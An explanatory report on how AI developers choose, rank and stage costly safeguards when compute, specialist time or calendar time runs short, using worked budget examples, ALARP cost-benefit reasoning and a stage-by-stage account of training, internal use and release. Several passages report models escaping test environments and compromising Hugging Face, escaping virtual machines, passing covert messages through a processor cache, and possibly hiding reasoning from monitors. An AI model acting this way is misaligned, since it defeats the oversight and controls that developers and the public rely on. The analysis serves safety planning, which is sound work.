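# Prioritising and staging costly AI safety measures when compute or oversight capacity is limited

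## What safety measures cost and which resources run short

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, security for the files that hold the system, or a limit on who may use it. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, combine many safeguards because no single one works every time. Each safeguard uses resources, which may include computing power, the hours of people with rare skills, or weeks of time, and some also make the system less useful to honest customers. A developer's capacity is the computing power, staff hours, expertise and time it has for this work, and it is often less than all the safeguards together would need. Someone then has to choose which safeguards come first, which can wait and for how long, and when to slow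 the building of new models until the safeguards catch up.

Most of these costs arise from how developers make and run a model. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what should follow. Training adjusts those weights until the predictions are good, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. One answer uses little chip time, but the total grows with every request. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, so it also involves a great deal of inference. The chip time used for training and inference is usually called compute. Many models now also work as agents, carrying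 out long chains of actions with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Before a developer can choose protections, it has to know what the model can do. Capability tests, often called evals, give the model questions or tasks in a dangerous field such as virology or computer intrusion. Tests made of short questions are fairly cheap, but tests of agents are not. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks. An agent may succeed once and fail the next time, so a reliable figure needs repeats, and eight runs of everything would cost about $320,000. A company that spends $50 million or more on training can absorb that, but according to the same source, university groups, journalists and public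 safety institutes run out of money before they hit a technical obstacle. Saving money on tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

Red-teaming, in which experts try to break a system's protections before attackers do, takes skilled labour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of it on one set of Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is about a working year for one person. Some weaknesses take a long search to find. In an earlier version of the same filters, the only attack that got answers to all the test questions took 100 hours to discover, so a team with only a week could easily have concluded that no such attack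 existed.

The filters themselves, or classifiers, are usually smaller models that check requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. They add inference compute to every exchange, and they also block some harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to inference compute and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That comes to 19 conversations in the sample, or 3,800 in every million. (The 2026 version brought the rate down to 0.05% for a small fraction of the compute.)

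Monitoring tracks a model's behaviour over a longer period, in training or in use, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It also runs mainly on inference compute. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company has not disclosed what share of its total compute that is.

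Alignment training changes the model's own behaviour. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and proper refusals, or uses reinforcement learning to reward responses rated highly by people, or by other models applying written principles. This takes both training compute and staff time to read data. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning include manual review of the training data, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says that retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo alignment training, and that a model trained to be too cautious refuses legitimate medical questions. Developers therefore combine alignment training with filters, monitoring and other measures, and need resources for every layer.

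Developers secure model weights against theft because a thief could run a copy of the model without the developer's filters or monitors. They now also need security to stop models from escaping. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's engineers then reviewed the affected research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. The main burden in this case was the engineers' time and the delay to research that had to wait for them.

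Access limits restrict who may use a model and what it may do. A developer can release a model to a small group of partners first, then to verified customers, and only later to the public, or it can require a person's approval before the model runs code. These limits need little compute, but identity checks take staff time, and people without access go without the model in the meantime.

In human review, people read content that automated systems have flagged. Microsoft employees do this for some content on the company's Azure OpenAI Service. The Frontier Model Forum thinks people may judge ambiguous cases better than a classifier does, but reviewers are slow, their teams are hard to expand as fast as traffic grows, and users may object to strangers reading their conversations.

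### Why money does not relieve every shortage

Money buys compute more directly than any other part of capacity, yet safety teams at rich companies have still run short of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it then had to Superalignment, a team working on how to control systems far more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team within a year. Chips running safety experiments can't train or serve the next product at the same time, so their price understates what a developer gives up by using them for safety. A developer can also shift compute towards safety, as OpenAI did when it put significantly more into monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

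Specialists are harder to find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studied assessments in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Few organisations are qualified to do this, and they may have to take staff off other tests and research. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The evaluators had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

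In that episode, compute replaced people but the quality of the work fell, though this loss may shrink. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If it is right, the shortage of engineers will ease and demand for chips will grow. Specialists would still have to check that the models did the work properly.

Safety evaluations can also take a lot of calendar time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the laboratory work behind making a virus. Benchmarks cannot settle this, because a model may answer questions about a procedure perfectly while the person following its advice still ruins the cells. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 access to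 the internet alone. Participants could work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without. The difference was not statistically significant, although the group with models tended to get further through the individual steps.

Only nine people finished the trial, so a bigger budget would have given a firmer answer by adding participants. It would have done little to shorten the eight weeks, because one task was to keep a line of human cells alive through three successive transfers to fresh dishes, and cells grow at their own pace. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, when developers had already begun to replace the generation of models it tested. A developer with six weeks until a release cannot get this kind of evidence about its new model,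 however much it spends. It can only rely on a trial of an older model, use quicker tests that provide weaker evidence, or postpone the release.

Refusals make a model less useful to its users but don't draw on the safety budget. A developer with plenty of engineers and chips may still hesitate to adopt a strict filter because of this loss to users. Hiring more reviewers will help only if they can correct wrong refusals quickly enough to matter to the user.

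### The binding constraint

The binding constraint is the resource that runs out first and so decides how much safety work can be done. Suppose that a developer has six weeks until a release and wants to run as many separate biology tests on its model as it can. Each test takes $40,000 of compute and 90 hours of a biosecurity specialist's time. The compute budget is $1 million. Two specialists can each give 30 hours a week, which makes 360 hours in all. The number of tests is then

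N = min(1,000,000 ÷ 40,000, 360 ÷ 90) = min(25, 4) = 4.

Doubling the compute budget raises the number of tests that compute allows from 25 to 50 but leaves N at 4, because specialist hours are the limit. A third specialist who could start at once would add 180 hours and raise N to 6. If hiring and vetting took up the first three weeks, the new specialist would add only 90 hours and N would be 5. With thirteen specialists, there would be enough hours for 26 tests, but the original compute budget would limit N to 25.

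Dollar prices are a poor guide here. The four tests use $160,000 of the compute budget and leave $840,000 unused, so the developer could add a filter that costs $200,000 in compute without dropping a test, provided the filter needs none of the specialists' time. A series of planning meetings that takes 90 specialist hours would look almost free in the budget, but the developer would have to drop one test to hold them. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. In this example, the shadow price of compute is zero, and only the specialists' hours limit how many tests the developer can run.

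### Four decisions, and who takes them

A developer short of compute or oversight capacity faces four decisions that are useful to consider separately. The first two are which safeguards to have and in what order to introduce them. For a model that is becoming good at breaking into computers, the developer might choose monitoring and network isolation but no extra filter. Staging means introducing safeguards in a planned order instead of all at once. The work being protected can also be staged. When OpenAI rebuilt its research environments in August 2026, it prioritised moving safety and alignment work into them, while many other workloads stayed paused.

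The developer also needs a trigger, which is a stated condition for starting stricter and more expensive protection. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Moving to those safeguards is called escalation. Finally, the developer must decide how long a safeguard can be deferred. Deferral means applying a safeguard after the risk it addresses has first appeared, ideally with an interim measure in place, such as restricting the model to known customers until a filter is ready.

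Published company policies cover these decisions unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and eleven describe security for weights, so the choice of measures is well covered. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine have conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development, which limits how long measures can be delayed. But none of the nine common elements METR found is a rule for which measures to put first when there isn't enough capacity for all of them.

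Developers' own staff make most of these choices. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) keeps these roles for the group and the committee, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. However, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI has broken up its central team for catastrophic risks, whose specialists supply the analysis, and moved the biology and cyber work into the teams that build the systems. The outlet gives the case for the change, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed without action, whereas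 analysts who work beside the engineers can get changes made. But when staff time is short, pressure from the colleagues beside them to finish a product may outweigh this advantage.

Outside evaluators can find and publish a weakness, but the developer decides what to do about it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and, over time, to a government body if the company has failed to act.

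Regulators mostly set duties and let companies decide how to allocate resources. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for risk and provide adequate resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both duties are likely to increase demand on the small group of organisations that Charnock and colleagues found were already stretched.

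## Ranking measures by the risk they remove for their cost

A developer without enough compute or oversight capacity for every safeguard can compare them by how much harm each prevents per unit of whichever resource is limiting. It lists the ways its system could cause harm, estimates how large each risk is and how much each safeguard would lower it, and divides that reduction by the amount of the limiting resource the safeguard uses. Many of these estimates are little better than guesses, and choosing safeguards in ranked order can produce a worse set than the same resources allow.

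### Putting a number on each risk

In its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the OECD accepts that a company may be unable to deal with every harm at once, and asks it to start with the most significant. Significance depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, whether it can be undone and how likely it is. A developer also needs to estimate how soon the harm could happen, because a safeguard that takes six months to build would not be ready for an attack that came in three. Sorting risks this way, known as triage, itself takes staff time, so the OECD suggests that a company with too many systems to examine closely should fill in a short questionnaire for every new one and save the full assessment for those whose answers indicate high risk.

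To compare safeguards, the developer must turn these judgements into numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each scenario from four factors: the number of people or groups who might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate these factors first for a world without AI and then for attackers who have a given model, and the difference in the resulting risk is the risk the model adds.

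For an invented example, take 200 criminal groups that each attempt five cyberattacks a year, with an average loss of $500,000 for each success. Without AI, 1.2% of the attempts succeed. With a certain model, 2% do. The expected losses per year are

without the model: 200 × 5 × 0.012 × $500,000 = $6 million

with the model: 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million.

The model adds $4 million a year in losses. A filter that halves the added loss removes $2 million. If it takes 100 hours of specialists' time, and those hours are the binding constraint, the filter removes $20,000 of loss per hour. Identity checks that keep 30% of the groups off the model remove $1.2 million for 40 hours, or $30,000 per hour, so the developer should start with the checks. Once they are in place, only $2.8 million of added loss is left for the filter to halve, so it removes $14,000 per hour. The developer therefore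 has to recalculate the ranking after adding each measure.

Real scenarios are harder to choose. Murray and colleagues combine standard categories of attacker, target and method to get 560 possible cyber scenarios. They keep the kinds of attack that have been common, discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and add a few that AI might make possible. Then they split each attack into steps that an expert can estimate. Small steps make it easier to see where a safeguard would do the most good, since a model's help with one difficult step may make the whole attack possible. But experts who estimate many small steps may each have a different attack in mind, and their combined estimate may then not correspond to any attack that could happen.

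Expected loss also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one certain death, but many people would not. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A developer can either give extra weight to very large or permanent harms, provided it states the weight openly, or take them out of the ranking and set minimum requirements for them.

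### Why the best ratio can give the wrong answer

Suppose a developer has 10 units of its scarcest resource and three candidate safeguards. A uses 6 units and removes 30 units of expected loss, B uses 5 and removes 24, and C uses 5 and removes 23. They remove 5, 4.8 and 4.6 units of loss per unit of resource, so a developer that takes the best ratio first chooses A. That leaves 4 units, which is too few for B or C. Choosing B and C instead would have used all 10 units and removed 47 units of expected loss, compared with 30 for A.

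Ranking by ratio goes wrong here because the developer can't buy part of a safeguard. If it could spend its last 4 units on four-fifths of B, it would remove another 19.2, for a total of 49.2, the most its budget could achieve. Some safeguards can be bought in varying amounts, such as hours of human review or the share of traffic a company monitors. But a half-finished network isolation project may provide no protection.

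Overlap between measures can reverse the choice again. Suppose B and C are filters that block the same route to harm, so C removes only 5 more units of risk once B is in place. Together they remove 29 units, one fewer than A, so A is the better choice.

| Purchase | Cost | Loss removed if B and C block different routes | Loss removed if they block the same route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 30 |
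| B and C | 10 | 47 | 29 |
| A and B | 11 (over budget) | 54 | 54 |

An eleventh unit of budget would cover both A and B. This pair would remove 7 more units of loss than the best set within the ten-unit budget if B and C block different routes, and 24 more if B and C block the same route. A safety team could use this calculation to make a strong case for the extra unit.

*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) describes the same conflict in risk management generally. Experts commonly advise organisations both to choose the set of activities that reduces risk most and to work down a priority list until the money runs out. These two pieces of advice are inconsistent when the effects of the activities are uncertain and correlated, which Cox thinks is often the case.

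Correlation between failures matters a great deal for AI because developers rely on layers of imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat them all, the chance of catastrophe is still 10%, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They advise researchers to favour, in many cases, a technique that fails more often but under different conditions. Their analysis was theoretical, so it provides no measured correlations for a ranking. A developer could roughly estimate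 the correlation between two filters by testing the attacks that beat one on the other.

Comparing whole sets of safeguards is therefore safer than ranking them one by one. Ten candidates make 1,024 possible sets, and a computer can discard those that exceed the available compute or oversight capacity and rank the rest almost instantly. Estimating the safeguards' combined effects takes much more work, because some are worthless without others, such as an alarm without staff to respond to it. The ratio of risk removed to resources used is still a quick way to drop candidates that use a lot of compute or oversight and remove little risk.

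### Minimum requirements and gross disproportion

Some safeguards should be exempt from the ranking. A minimum requirement is a safeguard, or a limit on risk, that the developer must meet whatever the ratios are. In a well-known example that Murray and colleagues cite, the US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A developer with such requirements meets them first, then ranks the remaining safeguards for whatever capacity is left. In the budget example, making C compulsory leaves 5 units, which is enough for B. If B and C overlap, together they remove 29 units of loss, one fewer than A would. If the requirements alone exceed the budget, ranking cannot help, and the developer has to find more capacity or hold the model back.

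British safety law instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave a safeguard out. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road, the Court of Appeal held that an owner could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice in money, time or trouble was in gross disproportion to the risk. Regulators call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, whereas spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. ALARP therefore requires a company to adopt some measures that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject, because a measure's costs must grossly exceed its benefits before the company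 can leave it out.

No formula defines "gross". According to HSE, nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, at the money values officials used for deaths and injuries in 2003. With a factor of ten, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. Under the checklist, a company cannot use such calculations to escape a legal duty, justify an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering.

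The test is stricter than a ranking for a developer short of capacity, because HSE holds every company to the same standard and does not consider whether it can afford a measure. If the costs and losses in the budget example were both in pounds, A, B and C would all pass easily. C would be compulsory even if overlap reduced the loss it removes to £5, the same as its cost. The three measures cost £16 together, and a company with £10 could not justify stopping at the best set it could afford. It would have to find the other £6 or reduce the activity that creates the risk. Where several options pass the test, HSE expects the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

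Whether a measure is reasonably practicable can depend on when the work is done. A measure that would not justify shutting down a plant may still be reasonably practicable during planned maintenance, and HSE expects companies to use such opportunities. An AI developer could similarly rebuild its security between training runs.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation treats the test as mainly a matter of reasoned argument. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a company has to explain what more it could do to reduce a risk and why it should not do it, and it can use calculations to support the argument. The usual starting point is relevant good practice, meaning controls that regulators already accept as sufficient in similar circumstances. There may be little of it for a new technology, as is the case for much of frontier AI. HSE then expects the company to follow what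 exists and to weigh any further measure from first principles.

Critics think the test leads to waste. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the court in *Quantum v Baker* called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and that a government taskforce proposed in 2025 to replace it with plain proportionality. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry. It complained that the regulator's guidance sets a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The target, it said, leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The complaint matters more when specialists are scarce than when money is, since an expert who spends a month on a negligible risk can't spend that month on a serious one. A developer that adopts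 a strong presumption in favour of safeguards therefore still needs a level of risk below which it stops looking for more of them.

### When safety competes with usefulness

A ranking also assumes that the people who draw it up can decide which measures to adopt. Often the person who wants more safety is an employee, researcher or official who has to influence a company with other aims. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when cost-effectiveness still predicts what a developer will do.

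In the model, a developer gives up some usefulness in exchange for safety, and is willing or able to give up only so much. There are two ways to make its systems safer: better techniques, which provide more safety for the same sacrifice, and a larger safety budget, which means the developer sacrifices more. That sacrifice can range from adopting safeguards that reduce usefulness only slightly to not training or releasing a model whose risks the developer can't control. Usefulness may mean speed, in which case a safeguard could be equivalent to slowing all the developer's staff and compute by 20%. It can also stand for risk, in which case safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness is the chance that no one else's AI causes one.

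Under that last definition, a safeguard can leave the world worse off even if it reduces the developer's own risk. It might cut that risk by one percentage point but cause a delay that lets a careless rival get ahead, raising the risk from others by two points. A developer that weighed both risks correctly would already have set its safety budget at the right level, so an outsider who wanted to help should offer it better techniques instead of asking it to spend more. The case for a larger budget depends on thinking that real developers give too little weight to the harm their own systems could do.

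The model fits what Redwood Research calls a rushed reasonable developer, a company that shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is under pressure, perhaps from a competitor a year behind. Such a company will want the safeguards that remove the most risk for their cost. The model can also apply when the company disagrees with the advocate. If valuable employees threaten to quit, management may accept safety measures up to a fixed total cost and let the employees choose them. The employees will then choose the measures they estimate remove the most risk for their cost.

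The model fits poorly when pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may have little to do with risk. For example, an inspector can easily confirm that a company runs a filter but can hardly judge how well it has trained its model to behave. The company might then pay for the filter even if the training would have removed more risk.

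A legal limit on the yearly probability of catastrophe would restore the link, because the company would gain by finding the cheapest real reductions in risk. Redwood Research thinks such a limit is unlikely to work. It predicts that companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which would seem insane to any regulator who believed it. If so, an official assessment that put the risk below a legal limit would probably be wrong. Redwood's post does not derive these percentages, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on them.

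Besides the ratio, it matters to an advocate in this position whether outsiders can understand a safeguard and check that the company is using it, and how much effort it would take to get it adopted. Redwood Research has favoured AI control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate alignment. AI control is a family of techniques for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developer.

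### Keeping expensive protection for the most dangerous tasks

A common argument against safeguards that use a lot of compute is that a company that pays for them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that people who make this argument usually assume the company pays the extra cost on every task. He proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the small share of tasks (less than 1%) that carry catastrophic risk. If these agents make a task 100 times as expensive and handle one task in 1,000, the average cost per task rises by only about 10%.

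Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that a measure too expensive to install across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable at the locations where the risk is highest or the cost lowest. An AI developer can likewise remove much more risk for the same amount of compute or oversight by using a safeguard only where the stakes are high.

Reserving expensive agents for dangerous tasks requires recognising those tasks first, and small errors are expensive. Suppose 1,000 out of a million tasks could lead to a catastrophe, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It sends 800 dangerous tasks and 9,990 ordinary ones to the expensive agents. The average cost per task more than doubles, with most of the extra money spent on ordinary tasks, and 200 dangerous tasks still get only ordinary protection.

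A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by making dangerous actions possible in only a few places. Companies already let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else submit requests. Similarly, a developer could give only its most heavily checked agents the passwords for a production database or for the computers that train its next model. An ordinary agent would have to ask one of them to act.

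This works best when the danger comes from a known permission, and less well when a task looks routine. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face came out of a test environment, and a developer that reserved its best protection for work on live systems would have given that environment only ordinary protection. The low average cost is therefore realistic for actions a developer can list in advance, but the developer still needs basic protection on everything to cover unexpected ones.

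### Ranking when the estimates are poor

The main criticism of the method is that nobody knows the numbers for rare catastrophes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that current risk management for frontier AI measures dangerous capabilities rather than risk itself, so developers can't know how much their safeguards reduce risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases, predicts that many quantitative methods from other industries will struggle in a field this uncertain. Even Murray and colleagues, who defend such methods, say that data on actual harm from AI is scarce. To check their process, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past incidents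 to compare against, and an expert on engineered pandemics would have far fewer.

Replacing the numbers with words does not solve the problem. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that qualitative rankings can reverse the true order of risks and hide very large differences between them. A company might, for example, rate any probability between 10% and 50% as medium, and any loss above 50 units as high. An 11% chance of losing 51 units would then rank above a 49% chance of losing 49 units, because the second loss is rated only medium, even though the expected losses are 5.6 and 24 units respectively.

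A range represents an expert's uncertainty more honestly than a single figure. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and calculates the total loss each time, to produce a spread of possible results.

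The spread in experts' estimates can change a decision. Three experts might put the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a loss of 10,000 units if it happens. A safeguard that halves the risk reduces the expected yearly loss by 5 units on the middle estimate but by 18.5 on the average of the three. If a cyber safeguard at the same cost reduces it by 10, the biological safeguard ranks higher only when the developer uses the average. A developer that trusts the three experts equally would use the average to calculate expected loss, but nine-tenths of that average comes from the highest estimate. The developer would do well to find out why that expert disagrees with the others before it commits its budget.

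A sensitivity check shows how wrong an estimate must be to change the choice. When B and C block different routes in the budget example, they remove more risk than A, by 47 to 30, and A would have to remove 57% more than estimated to match them. When they overlap, an error of 4% is enough to change which option ranks first. The developer should then treat the two options as equal and choose on other grounds, such as which works sooner or which prevents permanent harm. HSE warns that inputs to these analyses can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If errors of that size affect A, B and C separately, even the larger lead is unreliable.

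Some errors don't affect the ranking, though. If all three safeguards act against the same catastrophe, each removes a share of the same loss. Misjudging the chance of that catastrophe by a factor of 100 changes all three figures by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The uncertainty matters most when a developer compares protection against different catastrophes or decides how much to spend in total.

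When deciding how much to spend in total, it can be easier to start with the cost and work out how likely a loss must be to justify it. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of a $10 billion loss pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 1 in 2,500. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

Where they can't agree even on that, minimum requirements are a better guide than ratios. With ratios, a vast imagined loss will outrank everything else however improbable it is, or someone who wants to avoid the expense will pick a probability low enough to make the safeguard look pointless. The safety industries have an order of preference that does not depend on probabilities. ONR prefers companies to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, and only then to control it, with engineered protection ahead of rules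 for staff to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts this order to AI, starting with the training data, then the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem. A developer following it would consider removing dangerous virology from the training data before relying on a filter to block questions about it.

Minimum requirements use the same scarce capacity as other safeguards. If a developer sets one for every worrying scenario, it will again have more safeguards than it has the capacity to run and no way to choose between them. It should reserve minimum requirements for harms that are both very large and hard to reverse, and move a scenario back into the ranking when better evidence makes an estimate possible.

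## Deciding what must be in place before training, internal use and release

A developer that has chosen its safeguards still has to decide when to start each one, and the safeguard that removes the most risk for the resources it uses may not be the one to start first. An alarm is useless without the system that feeds it data, so that system has to come first even if it removes no risk by itself. Build times also differ. A filter may take weeks, but protecting a developer's software against the most capable attackers would take years, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025).

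Timing matters most for safeguards that are worthless if they come late. Better security can't recover model weights that a thief has already copied, and the thief could use them to build stronger systems. Developers also need to keep records from the start, because they can't create them afterwards. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend keeping transcripts of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, The Indian Express reported. The guidelines also ask developers to track where a model's output goes, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If a model that graded answers or wrote training data turns out to be misaligned, the developer can then find and remove its influence.

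Training can also undermine a later safeguard. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. The guidelines advise developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out what a monitor should catch. A developer that discovers this after the training run may have to repeat it.

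### Scheduling backwards from each stage

Suppose a developer wants to start training a model in 20 weeks, let staff use it from week 36 and release it in week 44. One team of engineers, which can work on only one project at a time, has to build three safeguards: an isolated computing environment for the training, monitoring that reads that environment's logs, and a filter for public users. The latest start date for each safeguard is its deadline minus its build time. Since the monitoring depends on the isolated environment, that environment must be finished by the week in which work on monitoring has to begin.

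| Safeguard | Weeks to build | Deadline | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 12 | Week 44, release | Week 32 |
| Monitoring | 8 | Week 20, training | Week 12 |
| Isolation | 14 | Week 12, start of work on monitoring | Two weeks ago |

Even if the team starts on isolation today, it will not finish the monitoring until week 22, so training will start two weeks late and the release will move to week 46. The filter will be ready in week 34, 12 weeks before the release. Suppose the team instead builds the filter first because it removes the most risk per hour of work. The team will then finish isolation in week 26 and monitoring in week 34, and the release will move to week 58. Building the filter first therefore delays the release by another 12 weeks, and the developer may be tempted to avoid that delay by starting training without isolation.

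If isolation takes four weeks longer than planned, everything is delayed by four weeks, whereas the filter could overrun by up to 12 weeks without delaying the release. Any spare engineers should therefore help with isolation. The developer could also start with a smaller model that is safe to train under its existing protection. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

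### Which safeguards matter most at each stage

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it handles these decisions, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own employees) and external deployment. OpenAI uses several layers of protection throughout but relies on different ones at different stages.

During research, which includes training, OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment and relies most on isolation and monitoring. It runs models in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, and in virtual machines, which separate the program from the computer underneath. It also cuts the whole computing cluster off from the live internet, which is practical because training and most tests don't need it. Models still have to learn to use websites, so OpenAI built an offline world of saved web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI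 says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI set teams of its own models to attack the isolation, and they escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way to send each other messages through a processor's memory cache. However, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is a good reason to have monitoring ready before training starts, even when the isolation looks strong.

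Employees need a model that can do more, so they may let it use the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Isolation can't do as much at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system and live monitoring. It watches in particular for models that get round restrictions or send sensitive data where they shouldn't.

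Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives reasons not to put off safety measures for internal use, even though no customer is involved. Internal models write much of the code for their successors (over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, according to the company), and a misaligned one could quietly falsify experiments or steer researchers in the wrong direction. Employees may also have access to versions without the usual protections. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models that reached the higher of two capability thresholds. For models that reached only the lower one, safeguards could wait until deployment. Treating internal use as a separate stage with its own review leaves less room for that delay.

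After release, people connect the model to computers and accounts that OpenAI doesn't control, so alignment and system-level limits matter even more. Monitoring remains necessary, and OpenAI now applies it in most internal and external settings. This sequence is difficult because OpenAI has to rely on alignment instead of isolation just as the model gains more access. OpenAI therefore needs good evidence of alignment before each stage begins, when the model has not yet faced that stage's conditions.

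### What a model needs to pass to the next stage

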